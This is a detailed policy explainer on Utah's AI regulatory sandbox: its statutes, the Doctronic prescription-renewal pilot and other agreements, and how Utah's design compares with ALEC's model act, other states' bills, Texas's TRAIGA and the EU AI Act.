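# Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy as a model for state AI regulatory sandboxes

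## What did Utah set up, and how does its AI sandbox work?

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a regulator lets a firm test a product for a limited time under adjusted rules and supervision. The firm can try something the ordinary rules would forbid or make too risky, while the regulator observes the results before deciding whether to change those rules. British financial regulators started the practice, and Utah applied it to artificial intelligence in 2024.

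The Utah sandbox is a series of one-year contracts, each of which relaxes a few named state rules for one company and one product. Legislators, think tanks and law firms elsewhere now cite the Utah program as a template. They often present it as a lighter alternative to the Colorado AI Act, which passed the same year and set duties for companies building or using AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

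### The statute

SB 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state Department of Commerce and required some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The Office runs a program called the Learning Laboratory, through which it studies selected areas of AI policy and reports findings and proposed bills to a legislative committee before November 30 each year. The Learning Laboratory also serves as the state's AI sandbox. Under the program, the Office may sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract with a company and the relevant state agency that relaxes named rules on set conditions. The relief can be permission to do something a rule would otherwise block, a period to fix violations before any penalty, or a reduced fine.

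The legislature gave a single agency a general power to waive rules instead of writing exemptions for AI products one at a time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) counts this as the design's main strength, since established interest groups find it easier to lobby against reforms case by case. The essay also warns that company-by-company relief invites favoritism and is hard to scale.

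HB 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), rewrote much of this with effect from May 6, 2026. Under the current text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a company that wants an agreement must show the Office that:

- it has the technical expertise to develop, deploy and supervise the product responsibly;
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
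- the product offers potentially substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement;
- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks;
- risk assessments support the scale, scope and length of the test.

None of these is a numerical test, and "may outweigh" is not a demanding standard, so most of the protection has to come from the individual contract. Each contract must specify the limits on how the company may use the product, the safeguards, the relief granted, any disclosures to consumers, and the reporting that lets the Office carry out audits. The Office must now perform these audits regularly while an agreement is in effect.

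According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the activity also signs the agreement. In practice, that agency has mostly been the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors, therapists and other professionals. An agreement adjusts how a rule applies to one company, and changing the rule for everyone still requires the legislature or the agency's own rulemaking. The company must still follow every law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify, and the Office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

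An initial agreement may last up to 12 months. The Office may then grant up to two 12-month extensions, for a maximum of three years. Descriptions that mention only one extension are based on the 2024 text, which HB 320 replaced.

HB 320 made other changes that outside summaries tend to omit. It added the joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how an existing rule applies to an AI product but waives nothing. It let courts, public schools and universities, and local governments take part alongside state agencies. It changed the Learning Laboratory's stated purpose from encouraging AI development to encouraging "responsible deployment". It also repealed a section that had required every participant to report consumer harm and privacy breaches to the Office immediately. Participants now have to do so only if an agreement or an Office rule requires it.

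### Getting in, and reporting afterwards

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for health products, which make up nearly all of the Office's business so far. The company starts with an informal conversation with the Office. It then submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets the Office to discuss it, and the Office brings in the relevant agencies at that stage. Next, the company submits an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages. Office staff read it first, followed by outside clinical, technical and public health reviewers. After another meeting, the company gives the Office a demo or test version to probe for failures, along with its privacy policy, customer terms and insurance. The last two steps are negotiating the contract and signing it.

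Once the product is live, the company sends the Office data on performance, safety and adverse events every month, and meets with it to review them. It also files a quarterly report, and the Office expects a public report alongside it. The public report should disclose the pilot's current phase and how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with one another. A 5% disagreement rate means little without knowing how often two doctors would differ on the same cases. An annual report is due by the end of the eleventh month, along with any request for an extension or a change in the law. This timing fits the statute, which requires a company to request an extension at least 30 days before its term ends.

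### Doctronic

The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI chatbot answers health questions and can connect users with a doctor by video. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is titled a draft, but all three parties signed it in October 2025. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026.

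Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed clinicians. Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI may authorize 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions, and the Division of Professional Licensing will not pursue the company for unlicensed practice for doing so. The Division also relaxes parts of the telehealth rules, including the duty to make medical records available to each patient. It will not enforce certain professional conduct rules against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on an AI renewal. This seems inconsistent with the Office's FAQ, which says licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue, and the contract waives no privacy or cybersecurity law.

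A renewal generally starts with the patient proving their identity and uploading a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness, lab tests and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. It sends complicated or conflicting cases to a doctor. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, can also escalate it. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The contract lists 192 permitted drugs, from statins and inhalers to antidepressants and birth control. The Office has since removed butalbital and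 flecainide, leaving 190.

Human review loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The contract lists the evaluation measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. The Office later tightened the requirements for entering phase two. Each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move, and the Office must approve the move. A rarely used group could stay under full review for a long time.

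Doctronic's initial evidence was weaker than its proposal suggested. The company cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Matt Pavelle, who signed the agreement as chief executive, co-authored the study. Diagnosing an urgent complaint is also a different task from deciding whether to renew a blood pressure prescription.

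The results so far are reassuring but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the AI's disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. An outside team that attacked the system to test it found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the state's Medical Licensing Board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that the system tended to be overcautious. TechTarget reported that clinicians agreed with most of the system's recommendations over the first five months.

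These findings have two limitations. A doctor approved every renewal in the early months, so the clean safety record reflects the work of both the AI and the doctor. Most of the data also came from Doctronic, and the slides list third-party validation as an improvement to the pilot.

The sharpest objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In a letter of April 20, 2026, the board complained about how late it had learned of the agreement, and 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that phase one already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have drawn up such a letter in a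 public meeting. The argument about physician review addresses concerns about phase one but does little to address doctors' concerns about phase three.

The board did gain some influence. It now has a working group that reviews clinical proposals with the Office. In May the Office also examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. The slides list stronger record and continuity-of-care requirements among the changes to the pilot.

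According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), both federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilot depends on federal regulators continuing not to intervene.

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The Office's FAQ describes any continuation as the Office's decision but doesn't announce one. However, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on December 1.

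### The other agreements

By autumn 2026, Utah had named seven companies with agreements. ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer to teenagers for mental wellness, signed the first. The National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* (2026) also lists Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions. Legion Health and August AI followed Doctronic in renewing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's pilot covers only non-controlled psychiatric maintenance drugs.

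Utah's newest pilots, announced on October 5, 2026, test AI in acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and start treatment with creams from an approved list, while Expect Fitness may assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. The conditions are stricter than for the refill pilots because these systems begin care rather than only continue it. Two independent physicians must approve each AI prescription at first, and a pilot can advance only after physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stops. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts the product back under full physician review.

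Applications are open to any AI product that conflicts with a state rule, yet all seven agreements concern health or wellness. The Office attributes this to the state's heavy regulation of clinical care. Demand has grown. About a year after the Office opened, Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* found only ElizaChat on the Office's list of agreements, while the slides for the Medical Licensing Board refer to about 40 new proposals.

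### From pilots to permanent law

The sandbox is supposed to lead to legislation, and the closest example so far is HB 452, Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots. The Office chose these chatbots as its first subject in July 2024. Its director, Zach Boyd, told an interviewer at the time that they were "really unreliable", as Axios' *Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care* (2024) reported. The Office studied the field, signed the ElizaChat agreement and made recommendations to legislators. HB 452 then limited what a mental health chatbot may do with personal information and required it to disclose that it is an AI, which also gave companies a clear standard to follow. No 12-month pilot could have finished between July 2024 and the 2025 session, so the law grew out of the Office's research and consultation, with at most a few months of sandbox experience.

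On November 24, 2026, the Office posted a draft, written with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session, that draws more directly on the pilots. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows a pre-approved written protocol and acts first, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, start treatment or prescribe without "meaningful review", which requires a provider with the power to reject the output to evaluate it for that particular patient beforehand. Spot checks, checks after the fact and reviews done with too little time to judge do not count.

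Under the draft, directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only with a regulatory mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls such a system, including a developer, could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider can. Phase one of Doctronic's contract would meet the draft's definition of meaningful review, but phases two and three would not. The sandbox, now a place for temporary testing, would become an ongoing requirement for any clinical AI that acts before a human checks it, even though no agreement can last more than three years.

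It also assumes that the sandbox will still exist. SB 149 originally set the Act to expire on May 1, 2025. Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* notes that a 2025 bill extended it, and the Act now expires on July 1, 2027. HB 320 did not change that date. Unless legislators do, the Act will expire while the October 2026 pilots are still in their first year.

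## Who has copied Utah's design, and how closely?

There is little hard evidence that other states have copied Utah's design, though many people call Utah a model for them. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model acts for state legislators to introduce, credits SB 149 as the inspiration for its AI bill. A North Carolina bill repeats much of ALEC's wording but has not become law. In Congress, a Utah representative wants to apply the state's approach nationally. Lists of sandbox states often include Connecticut and Delaware alongside Utah, but both have only ordered plans for a sandbox, and neither credits Utah.

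Resemblance to Utah's AI sandbox is weak evidence of copying, because states were running sandboxes well before Utah built one for AI. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) lists ten states with sandboxes for financial technology or for business in general. Eight of them, starting with Arizona in 2018, acted before SB 149 passed. Utah has had a general sandbox since 2021. A legislator who wants to offer companies temporary relief from state rules could have taken the idea from any of these. Features specific to SB 149, such as a Learning Laboratory with a set research agenda or the phrase "regulatory mitigation agreement", are better evidence of borrowing.

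### ALEC's model act

In a tribute to the sponsors of Utah's SB 149, ALEC (2024) wrote that the law "later inspired" its own AI bill. Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* dates ALEC's bill to August 2024, five months after Utah's governor signed SB 149, and calls ALEC a conservative organization. ALEC describes itself as nonpartisan and has more than 2,000 state legislators as members, according to Morabito (2026) in *State AI Policy Toolkit*. Businesses and foundations can fund it, and private companies sit alongside legislators on the task force that develops its technology bills.

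The text of ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* bears this out. Its five eligibility tests closely track Utah's. The main provisions compare as follows:

| Provision | SB 149 as passed in 2024 | ALEC's model act |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the AI office | Department of Commerce | Attorney general's office |
| Research program | Learning Laboratory | Learning Laboratory, expressly open to open-source projects |
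| Parties to an agreement | Company, AI office and relevant agency | Same |
| Length of an agreement | 12 months, plus one 12-month extension | Same |
| Consumer harm or privacy breach | Participant must report it immediately | Same |
| Telling customers they are dealing with generative AI | Required of some businesses | No such duty |
| Inventories of AI use and AI rules | None | One of each |
| Expiry | May 1, 2025, since extended | One year after enactment, renewable for one year |

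The most important difference is that ALEC's model act leaves out Utah's disclosure duty, even though ALEC praised the state's "reasonable transparency requirements." A state that enacted the model act would get Utah's sandbox without the consumer protection that Utah passed alongside it.

Moving the office could also change how the sandbox works. In Utah, the Office shares a department with the licensing division whose consent it usually needs. Under the model act, the attorney general would appoint the director who negotiates exceptions to state rules. ALEC's toolkit stresses that the office would be an advisor, not a regulator, but the office could still sign agreements that relax state rules.

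One of the two inventories covers the state's own AI systems. It is voluntary, since the text says only that agencies "may" list what each system does, who supplies it, what it costs and whether anyone has tested it for bias. The other inventory is mandatory and requires the office to review the state's existing laws, regulations and executive orders on AI and assess whether each achieves its purpose without impeding the technology. The office must also look for gaps in the law, but only where the harm is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable". That test would exclude many of the risks that worry supporters of broader AI rules, since a risk that has not yet caused harm is easy to dismiss as speculative.

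The model act's definitions place the Learning Laboratory in Section 4 and the agreements in Section 6, but they appear in Sections 6 and 8. Both references are off by two, the number of inventory sections that come before them, so ALEC probably started with a draft closer to Utah's law and inserted the inventories later.

The one-year expiry is a weakness. A company that signed a 12-month agreement six months after enactment would still have half its term left when the law lapsed, unless legislators renewed it. The model act is also based on Utah's law as it stood before the Utah Legislature rewrote the program in 2026. States that follow ALEC's text will lack the second extension, the joint interpretation agreement and the requirement for regular audits.

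### Bills that use the model act's language

Cato says that several state efforts "appear to be influenced" by the model act but doesn't identify them. The best candidate is the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 747* (2025), which would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a Learning Laboratory. Its definition of regulatory mitigation lists the same elements as ALEC's, in the same order: restitution to users, periods to fix violations, reduced fines, and "other terms tailored to identified issues". According to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 747* (2025), the office would look for regulatory barriers to AI and propose ways to remove them, which is also the first task on ALEC's list.

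These similarities could point to either Utah or ALEC, but the North Carolina office's inventory of existing AI regulations, described by the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, suggests ALEC because it is one of ALEC's additions. The bill does follow Utah in placing the office in the Department of Commerce. Its sponsor, Senator Salvador, filed it on March 25, 2025, and UNC School of Government's *AI Learning Agenda* lists it as referred to the Senate rules committee.

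*Texas House Bill HB3808* (2025), which Representative Harrison filed on March 6, has a weaker connection to Utah's design. It proposed an "artificial intelligence learning laboratory" and an advisory council, and the laboratory's name almost certainly comes from Utah or ALEC. Texas created its actual sandbox through a different bill, TRAIGA, and Cato finds "significant structural differences" between that program and Utah's.

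No state has clearly enacted the model act. Morabito's toolkit pairs ALEC's model policies with case studies from the states, but its only case study for this act is Utah's SB 149, the law that inspired it. An organization promoting a template would normally showcase a state that had adopted it, so the omission suggests that none has.

### Utah's admirers in Washington

The most explicit attempt to spread the Utah approach came in April 2026, when Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, urged Congress to adopt it, as KSL's *Rep. Kennedy* reported. Kennedy got the idea at an April 2 meeting between Utah's congressional delegation and state leaders. State Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored SB 149, said AI companies wanted a federal version. Congress was then deadlocked over a White House proposal to override many state AI laws. Kennedy thought Utah's combination of pilots and consumer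 safeguards could offer common ground, and suggested that the administration "might just lift the template that already is working".

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, also saw the idea as a possible compromise. But Kennedy was describing a pitch to the administration, and there was no bill text to compare with Utah's. Nothing suggests that the idea has since become a bill.

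Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a federal sandbox bill, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy temporarily waive federal regulations that impede new AI products. Developers would request the waivers, which could cover the Food and Drug Administration's approval requirements, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*. Utah cannot waive federal rules, but the bill could give a product like Doctronic's formal federal permission.

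The claim that Cruz's bill descends from Utah's law comes from Chris Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a Utah-based think tank. "This is definitely a Utah model," he told the Deseret News. Koopman supports the approach and hoped to see it in federal legislation, so his remark is partly advocacy. He was also referring to the "sandbox perspective" that Utah brought to AI policy, not to specific provisions. Both schemes offer temporary relief at a company's request, but so do the older state sandboxes.

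Manatt reports that the SANDBOX Act made no progress in 2025. In April 2026, Koopman said that Congress had not started drafting the wider AI bill that might include a sandbox, but he expected the bill to advance that summer. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft on June 4. Manatt Health's summary of the draft covers plans for catastrophic risks, third-party audits and a three-year preemption of state laws on AI model development, but does not mention a sandbox.

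The Trump administration has endorsed sandboxes in general terms. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence around the country", according to Manatt's summary. The White House's March 2026 framework also supports them. A state can cite both documents in favor of having a sandbox, but they give no reason to choose Utah's design.

### Connecticut and Delaware have plans, not programs

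Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, is a 39-section law on subjects ranging from companion chatbots to layoff notices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* correctly says the law involves "planning for a potential sandbox, not the immediate launch of one". Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) wrongly states that it "sets up a regulatory sandbox".

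The sandbox section of Connecticut's bill requires the state's economic development commissioner to draw up a plan with the banking, administrative services, public health and insurance commissioners, according to the bill analysis by the legislature's research office (OLR, 2026). The program must let companies test products for a limited time under reduced licensing and other legal requirements. The section takes effect on July 1, 2027, and the commissioner must recommend any necessary legislation by January 1, 2028. Legislators might not approve the sandbox, and even if they do, it might not open until well into 2028.

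OLR's account of the section names no state as its model, but it lists contacting sandbox programs in other states among the commissioner's duties, along with assessing whether a reciprocal, multistate program is feasible. Utah's program is an obvious one to contact because the state has signed agreements with companies. Utah is therefore likely to influence the eventual plan, but it is not a documented source of SB 5. Reciprocity would be difficult under a Utah-style system, because a company exempted from Utah's prescribing rules would still know little about which Connecticut rules it had to follow.

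Delaware began earlier and has gone further, but it has no program either. House Joint Resolution 7, signed on July 23, 2025 (BillTrack50, *DE HJR7*, 2025), requires the state's Artificial Intelligence Commission to work with the secretary of state on a sandbox framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that can act on their own. The state's publicity helped blur the difference between a framework and a program. In a Delaware News release, Representative Krista Griffith, the resolution's main House sponsor, praised a "new sandbox program", but according to the same release, the Commission would now draft legislation.

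Several trackers repeated the error. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2* says that Delaware, Utah and Texas "have adopted AI regulatory sandboxes". FPF makes a similar claim about sandbox "frameworks", and Manatt lists Delaware among three states that have "already established" a program, though its entry on Delaware describes a drafting exercise. Delaware officials were more cautious. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission that "we have way more questions than any kind of answer", Government Technology reported. The Commission's *Annual Report 2025* said in December 2025 that a subcommittee was still working towards a draft.

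The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated June 2, 2026, would create a new type of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company, which an AI agent could manage. An established Delaware entity would own the company and test it in the sandbox. The owner would have to prove that the company had adequate capital and that it could shut the agent down.

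Some of the draft resembles Utah's system. Applicants must list the rules they want relief from, and the agency that enforces a rule can veto the exemption. Participants remain liable for civil damages and subject to criminal and consumer protection law. But its definitions don't use Utah's distinctive terms, and the institutions are different. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the state's chief justice, would decide on applications, normally within 30 days. The whole program would end after 30 months.

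Delaware's version would also be less open. The draft bill would exempt the committee's decisions from the procedures and judicial review of the state's Administrative Procedures Act. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, adds that the bill would exempt many of the records companies submit from the state's freedom of information law. Utah, by contrast, has published the full Doctronic contract. As of November 19, 2026, no legislator had introduced the Delaware bill.

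### Other state bills

Most other sandbox bills have failed. Manatt lists unsuccessful 2025 proposals in Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Ohio, although Ohio's was not specific to AI. Manatt Health counted four states with new bills in the first quarter of 2026 and three more in the second. By its July update, only Connecticut's bill had become law.

Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) describes the first four. New Hampshire and Virginia proposed general programs for testing AI health products under relaxed rules. Arizona's bill covered only AI that performs tasks close to nursing and required an accredited nursing school to oversee each pilot. Illinois considered exempting qualified research programs from its restrictions on AI therapy. All four legislatures had ended their sessions by July. The New Hampshire and Virginia bills are the closest to Utah's in concept, but all sandboxes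 share a general power to waive rules for a test.

Idaho and Iowa lawmakers copied a think tank's template instead of Utah's. According to Manatt Health, both states' bills came from a model by the Cicero Institute. The model would license clinical AI as a new kind of provider, overseen by a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice. A company would start with a two-year provisional license and have to meet safety benchmarks under state supervision. Unlike Utah's temporary agreements, the Cicero model would make AI a permanent part of the licensing system. Both legislatures adjourned without passing the bills.

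Utah's example can also lead other states to reject its approach. A 2026 Missouri bill would stop the state's medical, dental, nursing and pharmacy boards from relaxing any rule to let AI prescribe, renew or dispense medication. Manatt Health contrasted the bill with Utah's Doctronic agreement. Missouri could not make a similar agreement if the bill became law. Manatt's list of clinical AI laws signed by July did not include the bill.

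## How does Utah's sandbox differ from those in Texas and abroad?

Utah negotiates a separate contract with each company and names the rules it relaxes. Texas has passed a law that would let companies test AI systems without a license for up to three years, but the program does not appear to have opened. The European Union requires its member states to provide AI sandboxes, but these mostly help companies comply with the rules instead of exempting companies from them.

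### The Texas program on paper

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its sandbox provisions are in chapter 553 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (Texas Legislature, 2025). The Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, is in charge of the program and must create it in consultation with the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, a new advisory body. The governor, lieutenant governor and House speaker appoint the council's seven members.

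An applicant must give DIR a detailed description of its system and an assessment of the system's potential effects on consumers, privacy and public safety. The applicant must also submit a plan for handling any harm during the test and proof that it complies with applicable federal AI laws. Unlike Utah, Texas does not require applicants to show that they have the expertise and money to run the test responsibly.

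Both DIR and any agency that would normally regulate the company must approve the application. The House version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* left the decision to DIR alone, and the Senate's amendments added the other agencies. That brought Texas closer to Utah, where the head of the regulating agency has to sign each agreement.

Once approved, a company may test and deploy its system for up to 36 months without the license, registration or other authorization it would normally need. DIR can extend the test for "good cause", with no limit on how long. During the test, the attorney general may not bring charges against the company for violating a waived law, and state agencies may not fine it or suspend its license for such a violation.

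It is unclear which laws this covers, because Chapter 553 refers to "waived" laws but has no procedure for deciding which laws those are. Licensing requirements clearly qualify, but a rule on keeping medical records might not. DIR could settle the matter in its rules or in each approval. The protection applies only to action by the attorney general and state agencies, and the chapter does not mention private lawsuits or local prosecutors.

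The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as enacted, keeps some prohibitions in force for sandbox participants. They may not build or deploy a system intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Bans on AI made to violate constitutional rights or produce child sexual abuse material also still apply. Government bodies remain subject to limits on social scoring and biometric identification, and health care providers must still tell patients when they use AI. Most of the prohibitions on companies depend on intent, so they offer little protection against a well-meant product that fails.

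Participants must report every quarter on the system's performance, their efforts to reduce risks, and feedback from consumers and others affected. They have no separate deadline for reporting a serious incident. Unless DIR adds one, it might not learn of an injury until the next quarterly report.

The two programs compare as follows:

| Feature | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The Office, in the Department of Commerce | DIR, in consultation with the AI Council |
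| Form of relief | A contract that relaxes named rules | Permission to test without a license, plus protection from state enforcement of waived laws |
| Duration | 12 months, plus up to two 12-month extensions | Up to 36 months, plus extensions for good cause |
| Reporting | Set by contract; health pilots report monthly, quarterly and annually | Quarterly |
| Removal | The Office can end an agreement at any time, for any reason | The Council or a regulating agency can recommend removal for undue risk to the public, or for breaking federal law or a state law that still applies |
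| Public record | Full Doctronic contract and early results online; public quarterly reports expected | Annual report to the legislature; DIR keeps trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential |

Utah and Texas can both give a company three years in their programs, but Utah has to decide twice during that time whether to continue, while Texas could approve the whole period at once. Texas's annual report must give the number of participants and the overall performance of their systems, but it does not have to name the companies or describe the conditions they work under.

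### Contract or general permission

Utah's sandbox differs mainly in that the state and the company must identify each rule that impedes the product and negotiate what will replace it. This is slow, and few companies have agreements so far. But each agreement shows exactly which protections the state has relaxed and what the company must do in return.

A general permission to test would take less bargaining and let Texas admit more companies and treat them more alike. That would ease the concerns about favoritism and scale that the Foundation for American Innovation raised about Utah. But a license usually comes with safeguards, such as training requirements and professional discipline, and chapter 553 doesn't require DIR to replace them with anything like Doctronic's physician reviews. DIR and the regulating agency could require such conditions before approving a test, in which case the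 Texas program might resemble Utah's.

Commentators disagree about how closely Texas followed Utah. The law firm Davis Polk concludes in *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) that the Texas sandbox and Council "effectively mirror aspects" of Utah's law. The Cato Institute sees significant structural differences but does not list them.

Davis Polk is right that Utah and Texas follow the same general plan. Both put one agency in charge of temporary relief for AI products, and both have a public body that studies AI and recommends changes to the law. Cato is also right that the programs operate differently, since each has its own form of relief, initial term length and grounds for removal.

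Neither view establishes that Texas copied Utah. Chapter 553 uses none of Utah's distinctive terms. *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, traces the Texas sandbox to the EU's AI Act instead. That is plausible, because Davis Polk describes the first draft of TRAIGA, from December 2024, as similar to the Colorado and EU laws. However, the Texas program waives requirements in a way that the EU's sandboxes generally do not.

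### How far Texas has got

Texas does not seem to have admitted any company to the TRAIGA sandbox. In August 2026, DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, told the agency's board that appointments to the AI Council were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. No appointments appear to have followed by early December. The law requires DIR to consult the Council about creating the program, which it cannot do until there is a Council. TRAIGA sets no deadline for opening the sandbox.

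Funding may be another obstacle. Under TRAIGA, a state agency does not have to carry out a duty the law gives it unless legislators specifically fund that duty. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated that DIR would need eight new employees, costing about $1.1 million a year before benefits, and $3 million a year for technology, two-thirds of it for cloud hosting and computing. DIR expected each AI system in the sandbox to cost between $50,000 and $400,000.

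Those figures suggest DIR planned to host and test systems itself. In Utah, companies run their own products and send the Office data. This is much cheaper for the state but makes it more dependent on what the companies report.

DIR has since asked for less than the 2025 estimate, which was about $8.1 million over two years for its work under TRAIGA alone. GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI* reported that DIR's budget request for fiscal years 2028 and 2029 includes about $7.1 million for all its AI work, which has to cover training and AI governance for state agencies, support for advisory bodies, and more than one sandbox. DIR may have found a cheaper design, or it may be planning a smaller program.

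A different Texas sandbox has begun operating. SB 1964, another 2025 law, created the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2025), which helps public bodies develop and test AI with vendors before deploying it. It also allows testing without full compliance with the usual regulations, but its purpose is to help government use AI, so a company that wants to offer an AI doctor to the public would need the TRAIGA program.

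DIR first tested the SB 1964 sandbox internally. GovTech reported that by August 2026 DIR was in the early stages of work with six state agencies, and that several others were interested. DIR can isolate each test environment and delete it and its data afterwards.

The two programs also have separate advisory bodies that are easy to confuse. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) announced appointments in November 2025, but the appointees do not sit on TRAIGA's Council.

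### The British original

*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), traces the idea of a regulatory sandbox to British financial technology in 2016. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran the 2016 sandbox for the financial firms it already regulated. Utah's Office does not license doctors or therapists, so it needs another agency's consent for tests in those fields. Utah's arrangement can cover many more industries, but the people negotiating a test may know less about the field than its regulator does.

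The British program also supplies some of the best-known evidence that sandboxes work. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) cites a major study in which participants raised significantly more capital after joining than comparable firms outside the sandbox. Admission probably helped companies attract investors, but the finding gives little indication of whether customers were safer or the FCA wrote better rules. Critics also argue that a sandbox can make products look properly regulated without addressing wider risks.

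Investment is an even weaker measure of success for Utah's health pilots than for trials of financial products. A refund can often make up for savings lost to a failed financial product, but money is a poorer remedy for an injury from the wrong drug.

### The European Union

Sandboxes under the EU's 2024 AI Act broadly resemble Utah's. Participation is voluntary, and the company and regulator agree on a plan for a limited test, which may take place in real-world conditions.

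Utah can change what a company has to do. The EU offers much narrower relief, mainly protecting companies that make mistakes while trying to comply. According to The Regulatory Review, a participant that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for violations during the test, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

Utah's milder tools, such as reduced fines and joint interpretation agreements, are closer to the European approach. A company that only needs to know how the law applies to its product would get similar help from a Utah interpretation agreement and an EU sandbox.

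The programs also differ in what happens after testing. An EU participant can use documents from its test as evidence that the product complies with the AI Act, which should make the product easier to sell. A Utah company that relies on a waiver will eventually need a change in the law, because its agreement must end after three years. Regulators in both systems learn from the tests. EU authorities must report results and incidents to the EU's AI Office each year, partly to inform revisions of the rules.

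Europe's sandboxes are behind schedule. Member states originally had until August 2, 2026, to set them up, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* now requires each country to have a national sandbox in operation by August 2, 2027, although countries can share one. The amendments also let the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

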